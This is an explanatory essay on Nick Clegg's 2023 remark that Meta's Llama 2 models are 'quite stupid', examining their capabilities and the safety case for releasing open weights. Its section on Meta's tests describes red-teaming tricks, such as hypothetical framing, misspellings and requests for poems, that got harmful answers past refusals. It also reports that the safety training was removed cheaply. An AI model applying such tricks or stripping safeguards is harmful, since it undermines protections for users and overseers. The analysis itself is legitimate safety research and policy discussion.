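# Nick Clegg's "quite stupid" interview on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, July 2023

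## What did Clegg say on the Today programme, and why then?

On 19 July 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, gave an interview to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. A day earlier Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had released its newest AI language model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Clegg defended the decision, saying that the models were "in many ways" "quite stupid", that many of the warnings about AI as a threat to humanity concerned systems nobody had yet built, and that Llama 2 was safer than its rivals. Reports differ on which rivals he meant.

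### Clegg's job

As leader of the Liberal Democrats, Clegg was Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 in a coalition with the Conservatives. He lost his seat in the House of Commons at the 2017 election and joined Facebook, now Meta, the following year to run its global policy work.

In February 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promoted Clegg to lead on all policy matters. Culliford (2022), in *Meta names Nick Clegg president of global affairs*, took this as a sign that Zuckerberg would be less involved in policy. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed someone "at the level of myself" to represent it on policy globally. That June the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced her departure, and Fortune (2022) judged that this left Clegg as "the closest thing to Zuckerberg's equal". Former employees told the magazine that Zuckerberg wanted some distance from contentious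 political subjects, so Clegg spoke for Meta on most of them. When he discussed Llama 2 on the radio, he was therefore presenting the company's position as a politician rather than an engineer.

He left Meta in early 2025 and is now a general partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). His view of the warnings has not softened much. *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* (Lester, 2026) reported that he called the idea of a Terminator-style robot "just nonsense" that October.

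### What Meta released

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions, write and code. The model stores what it learns as numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. In 2023, companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet. In an open release, a company publishes the weights for download. Meta still makes such releases, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned one for its model Muse Spark 1.2.

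The weights are the expensive part. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the new models, puts the computing for the first stage of training at 3.3 million hours on specialised chips. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free.

Meta published two kinds of Llama 2 model, a base model and a chat model. Touvron and colleagues first trained the base model on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of publicly available text. It can continue a passage of text but has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. To make the chat model, Llama 2-Chat, the researchers trained the base model on example prompts paired with good answers. Then they collected people's judgements of which answers were better, trained separate "reward" models to predict those judgements, and adjusted the chat model towards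 answers that scored well. They repeated this last stage several times, collecting new judgements as the model improved.

Both kinds came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently (test it by trying to make it produce harmful output).

Meta (2023) announced the release of Llama 2 on 18 July. The models were free for research and commercial use, and Microsoft was the "preferred partner". Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the arrangement on stage at a company event, and Microsoft offered Llama 2 to customers of its Azure cloud service from that day. The models were also available through Amazon's cloud service and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

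Meta called all this "open source", and most of the press did too, but the label is disputed. Users had to accept a policy that ruled out certain uses, and Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* noted at the time that the release did not technically qualify as open source. In The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, which publishes a definition of the term, later accused Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry" into following Meta's usage.

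### Why Meta did it, and why Clegg had to defend it

Llama 2's release looked like less of a leap because its predecessor had already leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week after the company began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model, a link for peer-to-peer downloading, on the web forum 4chan, so anyone could get it. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March. Meta said it would continue with open research despite the leak, Fortune (2023) reported that month.

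The leak led Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), to write to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, and asked what risk assessment the company had done and whether it had any policy on which models were too capable to publish. Six weeks later Meta released the model's successor to the public and permitted commercial use.

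Meta's reasons for making Llama 2 available to outside developers were partly commercial. "We're not a charity," Clegg told the American broadcaster NPR. Meta expected the developers to improve on Llama 2 and meant to build their improvements into its own products. Axios interpreted the release as an attempt to catch up with ChatGPT. In its announcement, Meta also argued on safety grounds that a large community of developers would find and fix faults faster than one company could.

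Meta acknowledged that this argument had limits. In June it had dropped a plan to openly release Voicebox, a model that reproduces human voices, because it feared people would use it to deceive. A week before the Llama 2 launch, Clegg had written that safety sometimes requires keeping a model closed. Meta's case for releasing Llama 2 therefore depended on the model being weak enough to release safely, and Clegg's "quite stupid" remark was part of that case, even if it sounded offhand.

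### The interview

This account relies on press reports of the broadcast, which do not name the interviewer, and the order of the remarks is reconstructed from them. Taylor (2023), *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…*, which Fortune published online at 12:25 London time the same day, has the fullest quotations. The British news agency PA was quicker, and LBC's copy of its story, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), is timed at 10:44 that morning. The Independent and The Irish Times ran versions of the same text under almost the same headline.

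Clegg appears to have begun by saying that the hype about AI had run ahead of the technology. He said many of the existential warnings concerned "so-called" superintelligent models that did not currently exist. In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Clegg described the feared system as one that develops autonomy and agency, thinks for itself and reproduces itself.

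Clegg said the models Meta was releasing fell "far, far, far short of that" and that "in many ways they're quite stupid". He described them as, in effect, "vast textual databases" that acted like "great gigantic auto-fill tools", guessing the next word in reply to whatever a user typed. He said they had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

In PA's sequence, Clegg next addressed objections to open release. He dismissed the computer scientist Wendy Hall's comparison with nuclear weapons as "complete hyperbole", and argued that companies could no longer choose whether such models became public, since others were publishing them all the time. He said 350 people had spent months "stress-testing" Meta's models and, at or near the end, claimed that Llama 2 was safer than the alternatives.

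### Where the reports differ

Some of the differences are trivial. Taylor quotes Clegg as saying that the hype had "somewhat sort of run ahead", which sounds like live speech, while PA dropped the "sort of". The Irish Times quotes him as saying "run in advance of" where the other copies of the agency story have "run ahead of", so an editor presumably changed it. Taylor quotes him as saying the models are "far, far, far shorter" and adds an explanation in square brackets to complete the sense. PA's "short of that" makes sense without one and is probably what he said.

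Two other differences change what Clegg was claiming.

In the quotation, "they" refers to "the models that we're open-sourcing", meaning Meta's own, but the coverage rarely limited the remark to those models. The caption under Fortune's photograph had Clegg calling "A.I." quite stupid, and the headline applied the phrase to large language models in general. Neowin's *Generative AI labelled 'quite stupid' by Meta's Nick Clegg* extended it to programs that make pictures and sound. Firstpost's *'Current AI Models are very stupid'* misquoted the remark, although the article underneath had "quite". In British English "quite stupid" can mean either fairly stupid or thoroughly stupid, so "very" removed an ambiguity that Clegg had left. Most of the headlines also omitted "in many ways".

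A Fortune story of 1 November applied the remark to other companies' products. In *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears…*, Hogg (2023) wrote that Clegg had told the BBC in July that models "like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard" were quite stupid. Neither name appears in the quotations that Taylor and PA published on the day of the interview. Clegg gave another *Today* interview around the time of Hogg's story and the British government's AI summit, but LBC News reported that it was about elections and regulation.

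Still, the wider reading, that all such models are stupid, has some basis. Clegg called Meta's models stupid because they guess the next word, which was equally true of ChatGPT and Bard. But his claim was only about Meta's models, and that is easier to defend because Llama 2 was not the strongest model of its day.

Reports of Clegg's safety claim also differ. PA paraphrased him as saying that Llama 2 was safer than any other large language model then available on the internet, which would include ChatGPT and every other chatbot with a website. Taylor quotes him as comparing it only with "any of the other A.I. LLMs which have been open-sourced", a much smaller group. Clegg said he could assert this "without any fear of contradiction". The narrower claim is the one to test because a direct quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase.

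### The same message elsewhere

Clegg made the same point in other interviews about the launch, so "quite stupid" was not an off-the-cuff slip. In an interview Axios published the same day, he said that Meta was not trying to build "all-singing, all-dancing artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He said the Llama models were "much, much dumber than that" and called them "just a textual predictive pattern recognition system", which repeats his auto-fill remark in more technical terms. He also argued that Llama 2 did not belong with "frontier models", a term for highly capable models that could be dangerous in risky fields.

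Clegg was milder and more conditional with NPR. He said AI systems might one day become so powerful that they should be kept "under lock and key", but that the present ones fell far short of that. He did not know whether superintelligent models would take 24 months or 24 years to arrive, if they arrived at all. If they did, he thought governments, not companies, should decide whether anyone could publish them. Until then, he wanted rules on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. This is consistent with what he told the BBC, but it leaves much more room for the warnings to come true, perhaps within two years.

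Axios opened its story with Clegg's awkward position of wanting people to be impressed by Llama 2, but not so impressed that they worried about it. In the same week that he compared large language models to auto-fill, Meta published its Llama 2 paper, whose introduction describes them as "highly capable AI assistants that excel in complex reasoning tasks", including ones that call for expert knowledge.

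## Were the models of 2023 "quite stupid"?

Clegg claimed that Meta's models did many things badly, and that a program which guesses the next word has "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". He said the models were stupid because they worked this way. But a program can work by a simple method and still do well at hard tasks, so the two claims need separate tests.

### How well Llama 2 performed

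Touvron and colleagues compared the largest Llama 2 base model, which had 70 billion parameters, with two OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, and the much stronger GPT-4. They took the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI's own report. The tests included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, from school to professional level, using multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and a program is correct if it passes automatic checks.

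| Test (% correct) | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Llama 2 was about level with GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and school arithmetic and clearly worse at programming. GPT-4 was far better than both. Llama 2 got 43% of the arithmetic problems wrong, more than five times GPT-4's share. It did very badly on harder mathematics. Touvron and colleagues report an average of 35.2% across GSM8K, the arithmetic test, and MATH, a set of competition problems, which implies about 14% on MATH alone. The smaller versions were weaker, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

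Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside Meta, reached the same conclusion in the week of the release. In *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023), he wrote that Llama 2 was the first open model to convince him that it was on ChatGPT's level, "except in coding", and that it was well behind GPT-4. He pointed out that StarCoder, a specialist programming model with 15 billion parameters, scored 40.8% on HumanEval, well above Llama 2's largest version.

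Calling Llama 2 "quite stupid" "in many ways" is harsh but defensible, at least for mathematics and programming. The phrase describes GPT-4 poorly, so headlines that extended the remark to all language models made it less accurate.

Touvron and colleagues, who had built the model, by contrast called the capabilities of LLMs in general "remarkable considering the seemingly straightforward nature of the training methodology". Clegg also started from the simplicity of the method, but concluded that the results could not amount to much.

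### Guessing the next word

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is". From the tokens in this prompt the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The result might be 80% for "Canberra", 12% for "Sydney", 3% for "a" and 5% for everything else together. (These figures are invented, and they treat each word as one token.)

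The software then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the top few dozen candidates. If it draws "Canberra", it adds the word to the prompt and runs the whole calculation again on "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which might give 60% for a full stop and 25% for a comma. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the text.

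Clegg was therefore right that the models "literally try and guess the next word". "Auto-fill" is a less accurate description. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explains that older language models usually predicted each word from no more than the five words before it. Llama 2 could use about 4,000 tokens, or several pages. The chat model's extra training had also shifted its probabilities away from what tends to come next on the internet.

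The procedure helps explain the best-known fault of the models of 2023, making things up. In the example, a program that draws at random will name Sydney as the capital about one time in eight, just as fluently as it names Canberra. Training on text rewards likely continuations, which are often true, but a model will answer a question about an obscure person whether or not it has learned anything about that person. Neowin thought Clegg's "stupid" was partly true for this reason, especially for people who wanted facts. Llama 2's results support this view. The 70-billion-parameter model gave an accepted answer to only 33% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine.

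### A "vast textual database"?

Taylor also quotes Clegg as saying that the models look for patterns "across billions of parameters across the internet". This conflates the parameters, which are inside the model, with the internet, which only supplied its training text. Llama 2 could answer questions on a computer with no internet connection, so if it were a database, it would have to hold the text in its weights.

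The model does not have room to store all its training text. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes in the usual format, at 2 bytes each. At about 4 bytes (four English letters) per token, the 2 trillion tokens of training text take up 8 terabytes, or 57 times the size of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a later generation, gives a lower figure of 3.17 characters per token for Llama 2's vocabulary on a sample of English, and the *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 3.78 bytes. Even at 3.17 bytes per token, the training text is 45 times as large as the weights.

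Llama 2 could probably memorise much less than 140 gigabytes of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns, so the models could improve only by memorising. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, but if the rate holds at 70 billion, Llama 2 could store around 32 gigabytes, or about 1/250 of its training data. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

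Models do memorise some text word for word, however. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a model was, given 50 tokens from a book, to continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time, so a high probability is strong evidence of memorisation. On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a successor to Llama 2, had memorised perhaps 0.6% of the passages in a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and when given the opening words of the latter, it produced a near-perfect copy.

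Llama 2 memorised text too. In a follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the same group tested the smallest version on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found that it would reproduce the next 50 tokens almost word for word about once in a hundred attempts. "Database" is therefore a fair description of how these models handle a few famous books, but it is misleading for nearly everything else.

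### Can prediction amount to understanding?

Clegg's low opinion of next-word prediction had serious academic support. Bender, a linguist, Gebru, a computer scientist, and their colleagues argued that a language pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings. A language model trains only on the forms, so in their view it has no access to the meanings and no intention to communicate. They called it a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". They argued that people still see meaning and intention in its output because listeners have to work out what a speaker believes and wants to follow a conversation, and they do this out of habit even when there is no speaker.

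High test scores alone do not refute this argument. Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from language tests and found that the models had been relying on them. Bender made a stronger claim in a later lecture, which The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. This cannot be literally true, since random guessing would score 25% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The claim is more plausible if it means that the model is trained to produce likely text, and truth is a by-product.

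The usual reply is that good prediction can require more than stitching. A model does not have room to store every sum that anyone might type, so to predict reliably what follows "36+59=", it needs some way of adding. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models contain anything like this, and by 2025 researchers had tools to look.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic, released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron in such a model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word or rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others. This gave them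 a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or strengthening the same features in that model and checking whether its output changed as they expected.

One of their prompts was a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time.

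This is good evidence that a program can produce one word at a time and still prepare for words further ahead. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and the substitute model only approximates the real one. The study also cannot show that Llama 2 did any planning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that larger models have more of this abstract machinery and that weaker models may have had less.

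Part of the study supports the sceptics. The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation resembled those in its training text but had little to do with the actual calculation.

Bender and colleagues could accept all of this. A model can prepare a rhyme on "rabbit" without any contact with rabbits, and if meaning requires such contact, or an intention to communicate, the experiments don't refute their main argument. But the experiments do undermine the word "haphazardly" and the idea that a next-word predictor can contain nothing more elaborate than auto-fill. That matters more to Clegg's argument than the question of meaning does, because he was arguing that the models were too weak to be dangerous, which depends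 on what they can do, whether or not they understand it.

### What developers added after 2023

Clegg was right about autonomy at the time. Llama 2, as Meta released it, ran only when someone gave it a prompt and stopped once it had answered.

Developers have since changed this in several ways. In reasoning training, they give a model many problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write out its working, and adjust its weights to favour working that led to correct answers. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can build on its earlier steps. Developers have also connected models to tools, such as web search and software that runs code. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an LLM together with a "harness" that gives it access to tools. The harness carries out a command the model has written, adds the result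 to the text and runs the model again, and this can go on for hours without anyone typing.

In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported giving such agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 without human hints, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without web access. It wrote roughly 18,000 tokens per problem. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. In mathematics, agents have gone beyond such exercises. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and agents have also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks.

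Chandra and colleagues noted that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics and, in their experience, were poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when one proved too hard. They also inferred from the results without web access that the models had memorised large parts of the research literature, so Clegg's description of a database partly fits GPT-6 Astra too.

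But it too is a language model that produces tokens, so a system is not stupid just because it predicts words. The results of 2026 show that the way a model produces its output is very weak evidence of how capable it is. They do not prove that predicting internet text is enough on its own, because reasoning training and tools contributed to them. In July 2023, Meta's own test scores gave Clegg better evidence for calling Llama 2 stupid, though the same comparison also showed how far ahead GPT-4 already was.

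Models that anyone can download have also improved, though they trail the best closed ones. Chandra and colleagues tested two downloadable models with web access, and the stronger, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 of the 50 physics problems.

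## Was it safe to let anyone download Llama 2?

Clegg gave five arguments for letting anyone download Llama 2: other organisations were publishing such models anyway, outsiders would find faults faster than Meta could, a few large companies should not control AI, Llama 2 was too weak to do serious harm, and 350 people had tested it. Only the fourth depended on the model being "quite stupid", and it has held up best. The testing did happen, but it supported less than he claimed. The first three arguments would justify releasing a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one.

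### Clegg's case

On the radio, Clegg denied that Meta had much of a choice. "It's not as if we're at a T-junction," he said, according to LBC's copy of the agency story, since companies were releasing models all the time. Other models were available to download, including the Falcon and MPT families, but Touvron and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 outperformed every open model they compared it with, so the release gave the public something new. Meta could also choose not to release a model. It had withheld its voice model, Voicebox, in June, and it held back one size of Llama 2.

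Clegg's second argument was that the wisdom of crowds can make an open model safer. In a Financial Times article the week before the launch, quoted by Social Media Today, he called it a "mistaken assumption" that publishing a model's weights makes it more vulnerable. His example was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers found that they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and its successor, BlenderBot 3, was more resistant as a result.

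He also wanted to take AI out of the "clammy hands" of big companies. *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'* (National Technology News, 2023) quoted the same article's argument that it was "not sustainable" to leave foundational technology with a few corporations, and that openness gave start-ups and researchers tools they could never build themselves. This argument is more about power than safety, and Meta, one of those corporations, still decided what to publish and when to stop.

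Clegg made the argument more fully in September 2024 at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. In the transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, he said that openness gave governments "complete sovereignty" because they could use Llama for health or defence work without sending any data back to Meta. He pointed out that encryption and the cybersecurity industry relied on open-source technology, and that Linux, the free operating system, had won its battle with Microsoft. He argued that when everyone can look for holes in a system, its safety does not depend on one company playing "Whac-a-Mole" with its own errors. By then, he said, people had downloaded versions of Llama about 350 million times.

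Llama 2 is harder to inspect and fix than Linux, which weakens the comparison between them. A programmer can read Linux's code, find a faulty line and replace it. Llama 2's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and Meta described the training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Outsiders could still test the model's answers, as they could with ChatGPT, and having the weights let them run experiments that a closed model does not allow. This access is useful for research, but it is very different from having thousands of programmers check one another's code.

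Clegg did not think every model should be open, as his Financial Times article and the decision on Voicebox show. His case for releasing Llama 2 therefore depended on how much harm it could do.

### The objections

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired a British government review of AI, was worried about regulation. In the BBC's report of the interview, which the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline republished, she asked whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself or would work with governments. She also said that open release was a bit like giving people "a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this hyperbole. Llama 2 was unable even to make pictures, he said, never mind "build a bio weapon". He was firmly in favour of regulating AI, however.

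Hall's comparison exaggerated what Llama 2 could do, but Clegg's remark about images was irrelevant because people who feared biological weapons were worried about written advice, which language models produce. Agreeing on regulation did not answer her question either, because a regulator can order a company to change a service that runs on the company's computers but has no similar way to change copies on private machines.

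In an analysis within the same report, the BBC called Llama 2 "a very powerful tool, whatever Sir Nick might say". People had manipulated earlier chatbots into producing hate speech, false information and harmful instructions. The BBC asked whether Llama 2's guardrails were strong enough and what Meta would do if they failed. Clegg answered the first question by pointing to the testing. The press reports of the interview record no answer to the second. The analysis gave Clegg some support by accepting that the leak of the first LLaMA had partly forced Meta's hand.

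Meta's acceptable use policy banned using Llama 2 for crime or warfare, Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Axios expected the rules to be hard to enforce, especially because people could run the model on their own devices. Clegg conceded that "you can't predict or litigate for all downstream uses".

The same rules were one reason Llama 2 was not open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence may not restrict what people use the software for. Advocates of open source could therefore complain that Meta had kept too much control, even though its safety critics wanted it to keep more. Whether Llama 2 counts as open source matters to companies that build products on it and have to obey its terms, but it matters much less to safety, because a criminal with the weights can ignore the licence.

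Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to open release in principle. In March 2023, four months before Llama 2, he predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Confino recalled the remark on the day of the launch. OpenAI made its money from closed models, so Sutskever had a commercial interest in this view, just as Clegg had in the opposite one. But Sutskever was talking about future AI, so he could be right even if Clegg was right about Llama 2. Clegg had himself told NPR that some future systems might need to stay closed.

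On 25 July, six days after the interview, the US Senate subcommittee that had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak held a hearing on AI. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Blumenthal said that Meta had released the first LLaMA with little consideration of risk. He acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work better for Llama 2, but suspected that business decisions were driving the releases. As an example of abuse that had already happened, he said a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, specifically to produce sexual material showing people without their consent.

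Two of the witnesses used nuclear comparisons of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a long-standing supporter of open source, repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: if nuclear bombs were software, would you allow people to publish them? Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the senators to imagine a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said the company would be partly liable if a customer made a bomb with it, whatever warning was on the packet. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* (2023), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, also reports a more modest worry of Bengio's, that someone could cheaply adapt a public model to act as an online troll.

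Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to Clegg's position. He thought the growing scale of open models was leading down "a very dangerous path" and expected serious biological risks from the most capable models within two or three years. But he said the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that on a narrow view he was not sure he had an objection. Anthropic keeps its models closed and competes with Meta, so Amodei had reason to criticise the release, which makes his concession better evidence for Clegg's position than anything Meta said.

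### What Meta's tests found

Clegg's boldest claim was that Llama 2 was safer than any other open model. The evidence for it is in Meta's technical paper.

More than 350 people did take part in the red-teaming, according to Touvron and colleagues, including Meta employees, contractors and outside firms. The testers tried to get harmful answers on subjects such as criminal planning, human trafficking and medical advice, with tricks such as hypothetical questions and misspellings. One tester found that asking an early version for a song or a poem reliably produced content that it otherwise refused to write. The researchers used the testers' findings to train the next version.

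Touvron and colleagues measured progress by counting how many successful attacks each tester wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so a tester who had needed about half an hour to get a harmful answer now needed more than two hours. This is a large improvement, but someone willing to spend a few hours could still get a harmful answer. At the same rate, a thousand people would find about 450 successful attacks in an hour. They gave no such figures for the larger models.

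They also tested whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They called the findings "marginal" and said they had dealt with them, and Clegg told Axios much the same. The published evidence for this is thin. The paper gives no numbers for these tests, and its list of experts, which may be incomplete, includes specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing but no biologists or chemists. Amodei told the senators that world experts had been "key" to Anthropic's own biological tests. The model's general weakness is a better reason than these tests to believe Clegg about weapons.

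The testers also looked only at answers in English, although they wrote some prompts in other languages. The researchers warned that the model's performance in other languages "remains fragile", but people all over the world could download it.

The researchers compared the chat models with their rivals using nearly 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. About a third were conversations with several turns. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat broke them no more often than the other models did. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next-lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna, another open chatbot.

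That result supports Clegg, but the researchers cautioned that their content standards were "likely to be biased towards" Llama 2-Chat. Falcon did particularly well on single questions, largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which left less room for anything harmful. But its answers were also less helpful, and it did much worse in longer conversations. Whether Llama 2-Chat was safer than Falcon therefore depends partly on how people used them.

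All of these tests were of the chat models, but Meta had released the base models too. ToxiGen is an automatic test that measures how often a model produces toxic language, including hate speech about particular groups. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs for the sizes that Meta released. (The largest model had 65 billion parameters in the first generation and 70 billion in the second.)

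| Size | First LLaMA, base | Llama 2, base | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.00 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13 billion | 23.08 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| Largest | 21.77 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

Safety training almost eliminated toxic output from the chat models, bringing it below ChatGPT's 0.20%. But two of the three base models were more toxic than their predecessors. The largest was also slightly more toxic than the biggest Falcon and MPT base models, which scored 23.44% and 22.61%. Meta had chosen not to filter the training text aggressively, partly because filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people and models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become safe later. Touvron and colleagues told developers to add their own safeguards before using the base models.

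Clegg's safety claim was too broad, because it covered all "the LLMs that we are open-sourcing". It was plausible for the chat models, but toxicity figures that Meta had published the day before he spoke contradicted it for the base models. The differences in toxicity were small, however, and the largest base model beat its open rivals on a test of truthfulness, another measure of safety.

### Why Meta could not take it back

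Amodei told the senators that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change how the model behaves. It loses that control over downloaded copies once it publishes the weights. If Meta had deleted Llama 2 from its website a week after releasing it, everyone who had downloaded it could have kept using and sharing it.

People who download a model can also remove its safety training, and Bengio later wrote in a statement to the Senate that removing it from Llama 2 had taken little effort and a few hundred dollars. The test results for Llama 2-Chat describe the model as Meta shipped it, so they are good evidence of what an ordinary user would see but poor evidence of what a determined user could do, particularly since Meta had also published base models without safety training.

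This also limits the argument about outside testers. When researchers find a fault in a closed model, the company can fix it for every user. BlenderBot 3 may have resisted misinformation better than BlenderBot 2, but existing copies of BlenderBot 2 stayed the same. Clegg told Axios that Meta would submit its Llama models to hackers at the DefCon conference in August, a month after the release. Their findings could improve later models and help honest developers add safeguards, but nobody could force scammers to update the copies they already had.

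The privacy that Clegg praised at Chatham House has the same drawback. It lets a hospital use Llama without showing Meta its patients' records, but it also keeps Meta from seeing when someone uses the model for fraud.

This doesn't mean that Meta should have kept Llama 2 closed. An irreversible release is acceptable if the worst likely outcome is tolerable, and in July 2023 the worst that people could reasonably expect from a model at about GPT-3.5's level was spam, scams and abuse. These are real harms, but closed chatbots and other open models could already contribute to them. The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a stronger model, because its makers have to judge in advance what people will be able to do with it for years.

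### Open models after Llama 2

The best experimental evidence on biology supports Clegg's view of the 2023 models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Those models were far more capable than Llama 2, so it seems unlikely that Llama 2 could have enabled an amateur to make a bioweapon. The result also counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, at least for novices. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, it did not test trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since.

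Clegg's claim that models would be released anyway is more convincing now than it was in 2023, mostly because of Chinese companies. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* (2026), he said that the leading open models "are now all Chinese" and that he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using them, since a country could run and customise them on its own computers. (He had recently joined the board of Nscale, a British data-centre company that might benefit if countries did so.) In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one without two American releases that October. When so many developers publish strong models, one company's refusal makes little difference to what is available, which weakens the case against any single release but doesn't make the models safe.

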